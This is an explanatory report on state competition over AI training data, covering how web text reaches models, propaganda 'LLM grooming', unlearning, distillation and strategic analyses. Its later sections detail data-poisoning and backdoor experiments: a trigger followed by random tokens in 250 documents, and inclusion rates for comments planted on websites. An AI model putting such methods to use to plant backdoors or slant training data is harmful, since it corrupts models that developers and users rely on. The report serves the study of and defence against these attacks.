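# Geopolitical competition over advanced AI and the contest for training data and the information space

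## How published text reaches an AI model

Many governments expect advanced AI to change the balance of power between states, and they compete for the resources needed to build it, including text. A language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to predict text by processing trillions of words, most of which people wrote for other people and put on the web. A state may try to acquire training data (the text and other material from which a model learns), keep it from rivals, or fill it with its own version of events.

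Whether publishing text to influence a chatbot's answers works depends a good deal on how the text reaches the chatbot. A web page can reach an answer through training, which takes months, or through a web search run when the user asks a question, which takes seconds.

### From the web to the archive

In January 2023, the Russian state broadcaster RT published an article that repeated a Kremlin falsehood about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, traced that article into a model.

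The text first reached Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which developers make many training datasets. A nonprofit of the same name has collected the pages since 2008 and gives them away. Its crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically, prioritises addresses close to the centre of the web's network of links. It obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner tells crawlers what to leave alone. It reads only a page's raw code and runs no scripts, so articles that a site loads by script are missing from the archive. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that one monthly crawl collected 2.14 billion pages in two weeks, 0.7 billion of them at addresses the crawler had never visited. The organisation does not alter its files once written, so a later correction on the publisher's site does not reach the archived copy.

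The crawler captured the RT article at least 17 times in 2023. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, which Common Crawl cites, found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive. DFRLab considers dependence on the archive greatest among developers outside the few companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

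### Filtering

Developers discard most of the archive before training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full recipe for a model from the Allen Institute for AI, so readers can count how much text remains.

| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl text up to December 31, 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| Drop spam and adult sites, very short or garbled pages, and everything not in English | 38.8 billion |
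| Drop exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Drop near-copies, keeping the most recent | 9.8 billion |
| Cut long passages that recur across pages | 9.7 billion |

The team then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics, graded the pages in each topic for quality, and repeated the best ones. In their example, they drop the bottom 40% and include the top 5% seven times. The grading program's standard of quality came from chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations. Science and software ended up making up a far larger share of the training data than of the open web.

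Seventeen captures of a news article are therefore reduced to one or a few, and the weight of the remaining text depends on its topic and style. No step checks whether the article is true, so a false story in clean English, on a site that no blocklist covers, has a fair chance of getting through.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the sequence is fairly standard, but developers add their own filters. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model whose developers kept only English and Chinese web text and used a classifier to remove "policy-prohibited data" from it. Filters can therefore screen for content as well as quality, and they are an obvious place for a government's rules to take effect.

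Filters may also explain why much propaganda never reaches AI models. DFRLab found nearly 10,000 archived pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation, and could not get Meta's Llama 3.1 model to reproduce any of them.

### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Software splits the text into tokens, which average about 0.8 of an English word. The model predicts each next token. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights to make correct predictions more likely. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine the model's output. The larger Olmo 3 model trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens this way. Pretraining took about 47 days, including two short follow-up stages on selected text. Web pages made up 76% of the main training mix and Wikipedia 0.04%.

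A model can retain some articles closely enough to reproduce them, though it does not store them as files. DFRLab gave the opening sentence of the RT article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a version of Meta's model that had only been pretrained. The model produced the rest of the article almost word for word.

The model's recitation of the article is good evidence that the text was in its training data. DFRLab's explanation, that Common Crawl had captured the article many times, is less certain. Meta removes duplicates before training, so the number of captures does not show how often the model was trained on the article. Reciting an article when given its first sentence also does not show that the model would assert the article's claims to a user who asks about laboratories in Ukraine.

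The answer that user would get depends heavily on post-training, the later training on far less data that shapes how a model answers. Olmo 3's post-training took about nine days. Its developers trained the model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then by rewarding correct results. Post-training can teach a model to decline a question or to prefer one account of an event over another. It also obscures what the model learned in pretraining, which is why DFRLab tested a model without post-training. A chatbot answering from memory blends what it learned from a vast number of documents, and with most models no outsider can tell whether RT was among them.

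### The same article through retrieval

In retrieval, a chatbot looks up web pages when it answers a question. If a user asks about the laboratories, the chatbot runs a search, which may return the RT article. The system gives the model the article's text along with the question, and the model uses both to write an answer, often with a link. This does not change the model's weights. If the company that runs the chatbot blocks RT's domain, the chatbot stops retrieving the article from the next answer onwards.

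Text enters a model more slowly through training, and it also leaves more slowly. Olmo 3, a model from late 2025, was not trained on any web pages that Common Crawl gathered after December 2024. JoyAI-LLM Flash, described in April 2026, was trained on pages up to October 2025. Text that makes it into the training data then stays for as long as anyone uses the model. People can keep using an open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download and run, long after its developer has replaced it.

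Two terms describe deliberate interference with this process. Data poisoning is placing material in training data to change how a model behaves. LLM grooming, a phrase DFRLab credits to the American Sunlight Project, is publishing large amounts of slanted text so that language models learn it or retrieve it. The usual example is Russia's Pravda network, whose websites are written for machines. Grooming can succeed through retrieval even if none of the text enters training data.

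### Taking something out again

Once harmful text is in a model's weights, a developer can post-train the model to answer differently, and researchers in machine unlearning work on making trained models forget chosen material. DFRLab's claim that only a full retraining will fix the problem is therefore too strong, although these repairs tend to be shallow.

Researchers test unlearning methods by training the model a little further on the forgotten subject and measuring how fast the knowledge returns. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model that had undergone one unlearning method was back at its old level within 50 training steps, while a model whose developers had strictly filtered the subject out before pretraining needed 350. *DETER* (2026) also treats filtering as much more durable than unlearning, and finds that filtering combined with suppressing the subject during pretraining is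 more durable still. Knowledge from pretraining also seems harder to remove than knowledge added later. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) applied unlearning to two models that handle images as well as text. Facts added by fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) were lost almost at once, while pretrained knowledge decayed much more slowly.

One counterexample is *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), which reports a method that kept accuracy on the forgotten questions at 3% despite further training. In a harder test, the researchers retrained the model on two of five forgotten topics, and accuracy on the other three reached only 15% after 1,000 steps. This is a real improvement, but the researchers knew exactly which facts they wanted to remove, whereas a developer dealing with slanted accounts of a war scattered over thousands of pages does not.

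### Passing it on

What a model has learned can also outlast the model through distillation, which trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Distillation needs little data compared with pretraining. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used about 800,000 samples from its R1 model to make six smaller ones, two of them built on Meta's Llama. *R1dacted* (2025) tested all six with 10,030 prompts on subjects that R1 censors. It shows one of the six responding to a sensitive question by introducing itself as DeepSeek-R1 and referring the user to the company's documentation.

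Censorship of that kind is visible in the outputs, but other traits may pass from one model to another through outputs that never mention them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the basic experiment, in which researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, have it continue sequences of numbers, and train a student model on those numbers. The student can then show a preference for cats too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) got a similar result with ordinary paraphrases. The student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal rose by up to 19 percentage points. The effect appeared even when the paraphrased text expressed dislike of the animal, so someone reading the training text would not have detected it.

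It is unclear how much weight a government should give this. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student descend from the same model, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it, in its title, to one fine-tuning technique. A result about a liking for cats also may not carry over to a position on a border dispute.

### Languages with little text

English is used on 49.5% of websites and Spanish, the second most common language, on 6.0%, according to the August 2026 figures in W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. *Mangosteen* (2025) describes a cleaned Thai web corpus of 45.9 billion tokens, while Olmo 3's English web pool has 8.14 trillion, about 177 times as many.

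Suppose an operation publishes 100,000 articles of 500 tokens each and all of them pass filtering. They would make up roughly one token in 900 of the Thai corpus and one in 163,000 of the English pool. If a text's influence depends on its share of the data, which researchers have not settled, the same effort would have far more influence in Thai. The same reasoning applies to any subject that few people write about. DFRLab makes this point about the laboratories story, which non-Russian outlets hardly covered.

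Fewer people also check text in languages other than English. Common Crawl invites the public to suggest sites in such languages, and by its own count it had added over 4,700 addresses from 67 contributors before it appealed for native speakers to check their quality. There is no sign that anyone has abused the scheme. A model whose developers keep only English text, as Olmo 3's did, will learn almost nothing from any Thai-language campaign.

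### Scarce text and the two contests

Researchers have also long expected good training text to run short. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, predicted in 2022 that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) revised this prediction because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be at least as useful as books and scientific papers, and models could train on the same text several times without much harm. The paper estimated that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

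Later papers still rely on Epoch's projections. *RePro* (2025) uses them and adds that standard filtering discards much of what developers collect. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites the 2022 version and notes that computing power is still growing faster than the supply of text. JoyAI-LLM Flash trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, about 7% of Epoch's central estimate.

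One answer to scarcity is text written by other models. Epoch's team wrote in 2024 that such synthetic data had reliably helped only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. By late 2025, more than half of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's second training stage came from sources that its team labels synthetic. Alibaba's Qwen3, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini generated some of this text. Much of it is still mathematics and code, which leave little room for politics, but its use makes the output of strong models a raw material for training others.

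Because data is scarce, states and companies compete for it. They can supply it, deny it to others, or take it. Publishers already routinely deny access, and have sent so many legal requests that Common Crawl now keeps a public registry of them. One way to take data is distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, without permission from the original model's developer.

Businesses as well as governments are in a second contest, over what the data contains. The same Common Crawl blog urges companies to make sure their content is in AI training data. China's plan to supply training data at home and abroad is part of both contests, since whoever supplies a dataset also chooses what goes into it. The aims of the two contests can also conflict. A newspaper that withdraws from the crawl protects its property, but it leaves more of the archive to sites whose owners want them copied.

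## What strategic analyses say about AI and power, and what follows for data

Governments have a reason to compete for training data if they think AI models will decide which states are powerful. Most analysts of AI and national security expect AI to shift power, but they disagree about how. Some think the first state to build a sufficiently advanced model could dominate the rest. Others expect the gains to go to the states that use AI most widely. Data matters in both accounts, but for different reasons.

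### Power from being first

Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if an AI company announced a model equal to a million top programmers. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), draws on a paper of the same title that he wrote with Joel Predd. Both concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across a wide variety of cognitive tasks.

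One of the five problems Mitre describes is a "wonder weapon" that appears suddenly, such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim cannot strike back in kind. The other four are slower shifts in national power, AI that helps amateurs build dangerous weapons, AI systems that act against their makers' intentions, and instability caused by the race itself.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) goes further by considering superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It describes weapons that such AI could help a state build. Some would let the state subdue its rivals while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure. Others would end deterrence, for example by locating every nuclear submarine and mobile launcher. A state with such a weapon would hold what the paper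 calls a strategic monopoly. Superintelligence would also speed up all later military research, so an early lead could grow.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival were approaching a monopoly on advanced AI, and that no state could count on finishing such a project because nobody can fully protect a large one. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

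The sabotage could range from spying, the mildest form, to missile strikes on data centres. The next step up from spying is covert interference with training. An insider, perhaps acting under extortion, could tamper with the training data or the model's weights, or hackers could quietly degrade the training run, so that the finished model performs poorly. The paper compares this to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. It adds that training results are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, so a developer may not realise that anyone interfered.

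This is data poisoning, and the motive is explicitly the balance of power. It has little in common with publishing slanted news for a crawler to find, because a saboteur wants the rival's model to fail, while a propagandist wants it to work well so that it attracts as many users as possible.

### Power from wide use

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, puts much less weight on being first. He studied past industrial revolutions and found that the countries that came out ahead were the ones that spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through their whole economies, not necessarily the ones that monopolised the inventions. When Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, asked him which institutions helped most, he pointed to education and training.

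In an article on China, Ding applies the theory to AI. He cites a study of job postings which found that machine learning was more likely to become a general-purpose technology than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain. According to *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, a page from the American think tank CSIS, he considers the United States better placed than China to spread AI because more of its training institutions reach a decent standard. He advises Washington to concentrate on "running fast" and worry less about restricting what China can get.

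Ding and the superweapon theorists disagree less than it may seem. In Senate testimony, Ding (2023) said that his argument applied mainly to economic growth and less to other ways AI could affect national security. Mitre accepts much of the case for diffusion, and told the senators that the history of military innovation favours states that adopt a technology well over states that achieve the breakthrough.

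In *The Great AI Game*, Johannes Späth (2026) tries to reconcile the two views. The Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip) published the analysis in July 2026 as part of its cooperation with Austria's defence ministry. Späth argues that there are two contests. The United States and China compete for the best models, and the disadvantage of coming second grows over time. Every other state competes over the terms on which it depends on foreign technology. By his figures, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%.

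Späth argues that most states can manage without a frontier model of their own because open-weight models are good enough for most of what governments want. He reports that open-weight models now catch up with the best closed models within three to six months, partly because of distillation. He concedes that this pattern could end if developers found a way to prevent distillation.

If Späth is right, anyone who shapes a popular open-weight model also shapes the systems that many smaller states build on it. A small slant in such a model might matter more than a large one in a model that only its maker uses. On both Späth's and Ding's accounts, AI can shift power without a superweapon, and the valuable data is fairly mundane: records from factories and hospitals, and enough text in a country's own language to make a model useful there.

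### What the analyses make of data

Hendrycks and colleagues treat computing power as the main resource. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to make a model and its performance on standard tests, and note that leading AI companies spend far more on computing than on acquiring data. A government can also count chips and track them across borders, which it can't easily do with data.

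The correlation is weaker evidence against the importance of data than it looks. Developers who use more computing power generally also train on more text, so comparing large and small training runs does not separate their effects. The argument about control is more convincing, because a state that wants to hold back a rival can withhold chips more easily than documents that anyone can copy.

Späth gives data more weight, naming it and computing power as the basis of military strength in this century. He thinks developers have already used most public data and that the valuable sources are now private. His examples include expert annotations, feedback from users of AI products, and institutional records from medicine, law and finance. Companies are also looking for text in Africa, Latin America and South Asia, which has led to complaints that rich countries extract the data and keep the profits.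 Governments from the EU to China have begun to keep sensitive data within their borders.

Späth's claim about public data is probably too strong, since Epoch AI's projection allows for the usable stock to last until 2032. But his conclusion would still hold if the web had usable data left, as long as the next useful document were more likely to come from a hospital or a battlefield than from a web page.

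Ukraine's defence ministry runs the Brave1 Dataroom, which gives more than 100 allied defence companies over two million hours of combat drone footage for training AI. Few other countries could produce footage like this, and Ukraine decides who gets it.

The analyses cover the information space much less. Mitre's testimony mentions neither training data nor propaganda, and Späth does not discuss attempts to steer what models learn. Hendrycks and colleagues include a section on censorship and misinformation, but it focuses on AI that generates falsehoods or helps governments suppress speech. As a remedy, they propose AI models that forecast events and advise leaders, but they don't consider what happens if someone has tampered with the text the forecasting models learned from.

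### How officials put it

Mitre and Predd write in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that policymakers and executives worldwide face the possibility that AI will soon match humans in nearly every economically and militarily significant field. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has proposed a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose the idea because they expect China to respond with sabotage or worse.

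In 2026, defence officials spoke about present advantages as much as future ones. Späth quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who compared the military's new AI tools to a Ferrari and said his only worry was the fuel, "which is compute". Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that technological dominance requires being faster than the enemy at every stage.

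The results Späth reports help explain the confidence. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which used Anthropic's Claude, helped planners select over 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026. In tests, a 20-person targeting team using Maven matched the speed and efficiency of the 2,000-person team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

AI companies have also started to guard the outputs of their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about rivals who distil their models without permission.

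These people clearly expect AI to change the balance of power, or think it already has. They talk mainly about chips and speed as the resources that matter, and in Ukraine's case also about data, though of a kind that no website network could supply or corrupt. Officials can believe in the shift without taking any interest in chatbots' answers about the war.

### From expected power to contested data

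An argument that connects the expected shift to a contest over data needs several steps:

1. Governments expect frontier AI to shift power between states.
2. How much a state gains or loses depends on how capable the models in use are, or on what they tell their users.
3. Both of these depend on what the models learned from.
4. A state can change what models learn from, including models it does not control.
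5. The expected benefit is greater than the cost.
6. So states that expect the shift will contest what models learn from.

**Governments expect a shift.** This premise has good support, and it concerns only what governments believe. Even if Ding is right that being first matters little, a government convinced of the opposite would still race. Mitre similarly says that perceptions of AGI's feasibility, and of the advantage of having it first, could matter as much as the technology.

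The weakness is that officials in the same government can act for different reasons. Those who buy chips for a defence ministry may never have met those who commission articles for a state broadcaster. Evidence that the chip buyers believe in superweapons does little to explain why the other officials publish what they do.

**Gains and losses depend on capability or on content.** The role of capability is easy to accept, since an army with better targeting software has an advantage, as does an economy with more useful AI.

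The content of training data is harder to connect to national power. A model that repeats a false story about biological laboratories can still sort satellite images or predict when a vehicle will need spare parts. The falsehood affects national power only if somebody acts on it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one way that could happen, although they mean it as a benefit. They want leaders to consult AI forecasts in a crisis, on questions such as whether China will invade Taiwan this decade, and suggest that people will trust the forecasts more when models from different organisations agree.

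That agreement would be worth less if the models had all learned from the same archive. Ten models trained on overlapping copies of the web can share a mistake, and a rival who planted that mistake would have influenced all ten. This is the strongest reason to think that slanted text could itself affect the balance of power. How much it matters now depends on how much leaders rely on models for political judgement rather than for processing images or maintenance records.

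**Capability and content depend on training data, up to a point.** Developers choose their data carefully because it affects capability, and a model cannot state a fact that appears nowhere in its training data or in the pages it retrieves. But filtering and post-training come between a published article and a chatbot's answer. The premise holds for training data as a whole, and researchers have run experiments on how much the small part that one government can write affects a model.

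**States can change the data that models learn from.** The data with the least strategic value is the easiest to influence. Anyone can publish a news article that Common Crawl might collect, but outsiders would have to break into a hospital's systems to alter its records, or into Ukraine's to alter its drone footage.

An intelligence service might well break into an AI company. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that these companies could keep out the most capable states, since trying would take years and drive away many of their foreign researchers. So the premise holds for technical data too, but the method is espionage, which outsiders would rarely see.

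Planting text in public also has a drawback that the strategic analyses do not discuss. The archive is open to everyone, including developers in the country that planted the text, and unless those developers know what to filter out, their own models learn the same falsehoods. This is a serious problem for a government that wants to damage the reasoning of foreign models, but not for one that believes its own account of a war or wants its citizens to believe it.

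**The benefit exceeds the cost.** Publishing is much cheaper than the other ways of competing. Späth puts the EU's committed investment in large AI computing sites at €20 billion. A few hundred websites cost a tiny fraction of that, and a language model can now write the articles, so even a slim chance of success could justify the money.

But this makes the premise almost too easy to satisfy, because if influencing a chatbot takes little enough money and effort, a government will find it worthwhile for many reasons that have nothing to do with AI changing the balance of power.

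The argument is therefore strongest for technical, industrial and military data. A state that expects AI to decide its future should want to have that data and keep it from rivals. The argument is weakest for slanted news, which the best-known influence campaigns produce.

### Chatbots as a new mass medium

A simpler explanation for those campaigns is that governments try to influence whatever people get information from, as they did with newspapers and radio and then search engines, and people now get information from chatbots. On this view, a state that publishes articles for chatbots to find is spreading ordinary propaganda through a new channel.

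Businesses can try to get their content into training data without holding any theory of world power. A hotel chain, for example, wants more bookings, and a foreign ministry's aim can be just as modest.

An example with made-up numbers shows why this could be enough. Suppose a government pays a contractor $150,000 a year to publish articles about a disputed border. Five million people a year ask a chatbot about the border, and the articles have a 5% chance of swaying any given answer. The government values a swayed answer at $1, which is what it would otherwise pay to reach one reader.

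> Return = probability of effect × audience × value − cost
>
> = 0.05 × 5,000,000 × $1 − $150,000
>
> = $100,000

The campaign pays for itself if the articles sway at least 3% of the answers. This calculation does not involve future models or a change in the balance of power.

If the government also sees a one in 10,000 chance that the articles will shape some future model in a way worth $1 billion to it, the expected return rises by $100,000, to $200,000. It would run the same campaign with or without this strategic motive, so an outsider who sees only the articles cannot tell whether the government had that motive.

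If the chatbot companies block the websites and the articles stop reaching current users, a government interested only in those users loses the full $150,000 a year and ought to stop. A government that also counts the strategic motive loses $50,000, and continuing makes sense only if it puts the chance of shaping a future model above 1.5 in 10,000. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so an official who wants to keep the budget can always choose a figure that justifies it.

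A state's text can also end up in a model without the state having any motive regarding AI, so its presence alone does not show that the state wanted it there. State broadcasters publish a great deal of text for human readers, and crawlers collect it along with everything else. The RT article that Meta's Llama model could recite may have entered the training data this way.

The mass-medium explanation gives a government no reason to collect industrial data or to stop a rival from training on the outputs of domestic companies' models. A government that wanted to spread propaganda would want the rival to copy as much of that output as possible.

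### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations lead to different expectations about what states do:

| What to look at | If states expect AI to shift power | If chatbots are a new mass medium |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Models that developers have yet to train | Chatbots that people use today |
| Route | Training data | Mostly retrieval |
| Subject | Science, industry and military operations | Current news, elections and wars |
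| Timing | Steady work over years | Bursts around votes and crises |
| Treatment of rivals | Deny them data and model outputs, or sabotage their training | Give them as much text as they will take |
| Response when chatbots block a site | Keep publishing for crawlers | Move to a site that chatbots still retrieve, or stop |
| Test of success | Whether a model gives the desired answer with web search off | How often chatbots repeat the message to users |

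The treatment of rivals is probably the most informative of these, because a state can't both withhold a text and spread it. But it can withhold one kind of data and spread another, so a government that guards its factory records while flooding the web with news may have both motives.

Several of the other signs are easy to misread. Governments restrict data exports to protect patients' privacy or domestic companies, and some would do so even if nobody expected AI to change anything. A campaign that continues after chatbots have blocked its websites may be aimed at future models, or it may employ a contractor who is paid by the article. A focus on languages with little text doesn't show whether a campaign is targeting AI, since a small campaign has more effect in those languages on both search results and training data.

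Timing is also hard to interpret. A government preparing for a shift in power will still want to win near-term arguments about a war, so a burst of articles during a crisis does not rule out a longer plan. Years of steady output on scientific or technical subjects would be harder to explain as propaganda.

Documents would be better evidence for choosing between these explanations than any pattern of publication. A contract that specifies which chatbots should repeat a message, and by what date, would support the mass-medium explanation. A budget or internal plan that justifies the spending by its effect on models not yet trained, and on the country's position once they exist, would be direct evidence for the strategic explanation.

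## Experiments on how much text it takes to change a model

An outsider trying to influence a model through its training data can write only a tiny part of that data. Whether that is enough depends on what the outsider wants to change. Researchers have used a few hundred documents to make models produce nonsense in response to a trigger. When they tried to change which of two companies a model favours, the results were less consistent and the effects often faded in post-training.

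Much of this research concerns backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, usually an odd phrase or string of characters, and then does something the attacker chose.

### A fault planted with 250 documents

The best-known experiment is an October 2025 collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the usual measure of a model's size, roughly its number of weights). They trained the largest on 260 billion tokens.

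The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The researchers then had the models continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the output. Perplexity is higher when the words in a text are harder to predict, so gibberish scores very high. A rise of 50 already meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work reliably on any model.

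Surprisingly, the number of poisoned documents needed to change a model stayed the same as the models grew, even though the 13-billion-parameter models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones.

In another experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. In fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to switch languages more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

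### What the 250 documents did not do

The study did not change any model's political views or try to. None of the models learned a false claim about the world, and they wrote normal text when the trigger was absent. The fault would be nearly useless to a propagandist, because readers would have to type a strange string to trigger it, but it might interest a saboteur.

Anthropic describes the induced behaviours as "low-stakes". The company is unsure whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for complex behaviours such as bypassing a model's safety training, which earlier researchers found harder to induce.

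The study also did not test whether the fault survives realistic post-training. In a side experiment, the team trained the language-switching models on German questions with English answers. The fault almost disappeared from Pythia, and about 100 examples cut its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%. But the researchers knew what they were trying to remove, as in the unlearning experiments.

The finding is easy to overstate. DFRLab's report on Russian propaganda cites it as showing that 250 documents can "compromise the answers" of large and highly capable models. Readers of that report will probably take this to mean that 250 articles could change what a chatbot tells them about Ukraine. Not all press accounts overstate the finding. Nolan (2025) specified in Fortune that a particular phrase or pattern has to trigger the behaviour.

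In *Puppets or partners?*, Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which replacing 0.001% of medical training tokens with misinformation made a model's outputs measurably harmful. They infer that a sustained propaganda campaign could bias later models. False medical claims resemble propaganda much more than gibberish does, but extending the result to politics is still conjecture.

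### A number of documents or a share of the data

Earlier studies assumed that attackers need to control a certain share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues mostly used 0.1%, or a billion tokens in every trillion. They argued that attackers could reach that share, partly because Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia before dataset builders copied it.

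The two ways of counting give very different results for large models. The poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens.

| Training data | Share that 250 documents make up | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
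| 5.5 trillion tokens (larger Olmo 3 model) | 0.000008% | 3.3 million |

The last row is calculated, since nobody has run the experiment at that size. A bigger dataset helps the attacker if the effect depends on the number of planted documents, because the attacker needs no more text than before and has more places to put it. But if the effect depends on their share of the data, the attacker needs more text for every clean page added. DFRLab's audit found roughly 40,000 English-language articles from Russia's Pravda network in Common Crawl by November 2025, which is 160 times the number in the 2025 study. Even if every article had passed the filters, they would be only about 1% of what is needed to make up 0.1% of Olmo 3's data.

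Which rule applies may depend on how much other text covers the same subject. A made-up trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, so the model has no other source on it. If the subject is the causes of a war, millions of pages give other accounts. *Layer of Truth* (2025), a study of models that developers keep training on new text, treats it as an open question whether repeated misinformation can overwrite facts a model has already learned.

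For damage to a model's general quality, the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the data was corrupted. The damage roughly followed a power law:

> Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, ε is the corrupted share of training tokens, and C and a are constants that depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The researchers used larger shares of bad data than backdoor studies do because they were looking for overall damage. So a saboteur who wants to make a rival's model worse at everything, as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, can't assume that a few hundred documents will be enough.

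### Comments on other people's websites

In most of these experiments, researchers put the poisoned text directly into the training data. An outsider first has to get it there, which Anthropic regards as the attacker's main difficulty. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, July 2026) measures how difficult this is for an attacker who posts comments on many websites owned by other people. The attacker has no access to the developer's data or systems and does not know which pages a crawler will collect. The attacker wants a future model either to repeat certain claims to its users or to perform worse.

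The researchers edited saved copies of web pages and posted nothing on live websites. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, found comments on 3.4% of them, and replaced those comments with their own. They then ran the pages through the published tools that prepare Olmo 3's training data. When the software reduced each page to plain text, 71.9% of the planted comments remained.

The filters removed far more. Rules on matters such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the remaining pages. Of those, 40.4% passed the English-language filter, and 47.1% of the pages still left passed the quality filter, so about 5.5% got through all three. Multiplying the stages gives the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training data:

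> 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The planted comments made little difference to whether pages passed the filters. Pages with the original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which the researchers do not consider a significant difference. Repeatedly revising the comments with an AI model's help did not significantly improve the pass rate either.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, claims that one company was better than another remained in 65.3% of documents and random characters in 1.2%. Rewriting would probably prevent a fault like the one in the 250-document study, but it lets through most opinions that look ordinary.

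At a 0.13% inclusion rate, getting 250 pages into the data takes about 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could manage this, but they take the figure of 250 from the gibberish experiment, where documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Their comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 47 tokens. Matching the 420,000 tokens in the gibberish experiment would require getting about 9,000 comments into the data, which would take nearly seven million attempts.

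The 0.13% may also be too high because it includes every page with comments, as if the attacker could post on all of them. By the paper's count of comment platforms, only 23% of such pages accept comments from people without an account, and counting only those pages lowers the rate to about 0.03%. The researchers also acknowledge that sites may have protections that a saved copy does not show.

### From the training data to the answer

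To test whether the comments would have any effect, Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data with known amounts of poisoned text. The planted texts contained no trigger and favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or Citroën over Renault. The researchers measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a new statement favouring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped. A score of 50% means no preference. The table gives the results for the largest model, before and after fine-tuning on clean instruction-following examples.

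| Poisoned share of tokens | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

A very small share of the data produced a clear preference, but fine-tuning removed most of that preference. The texts were formatted as chats between a user and an assistant, which are easy to filter out. Plain prose had about the same effect in pretraining, but its effect on the largest model disappeared after fine-tuning.

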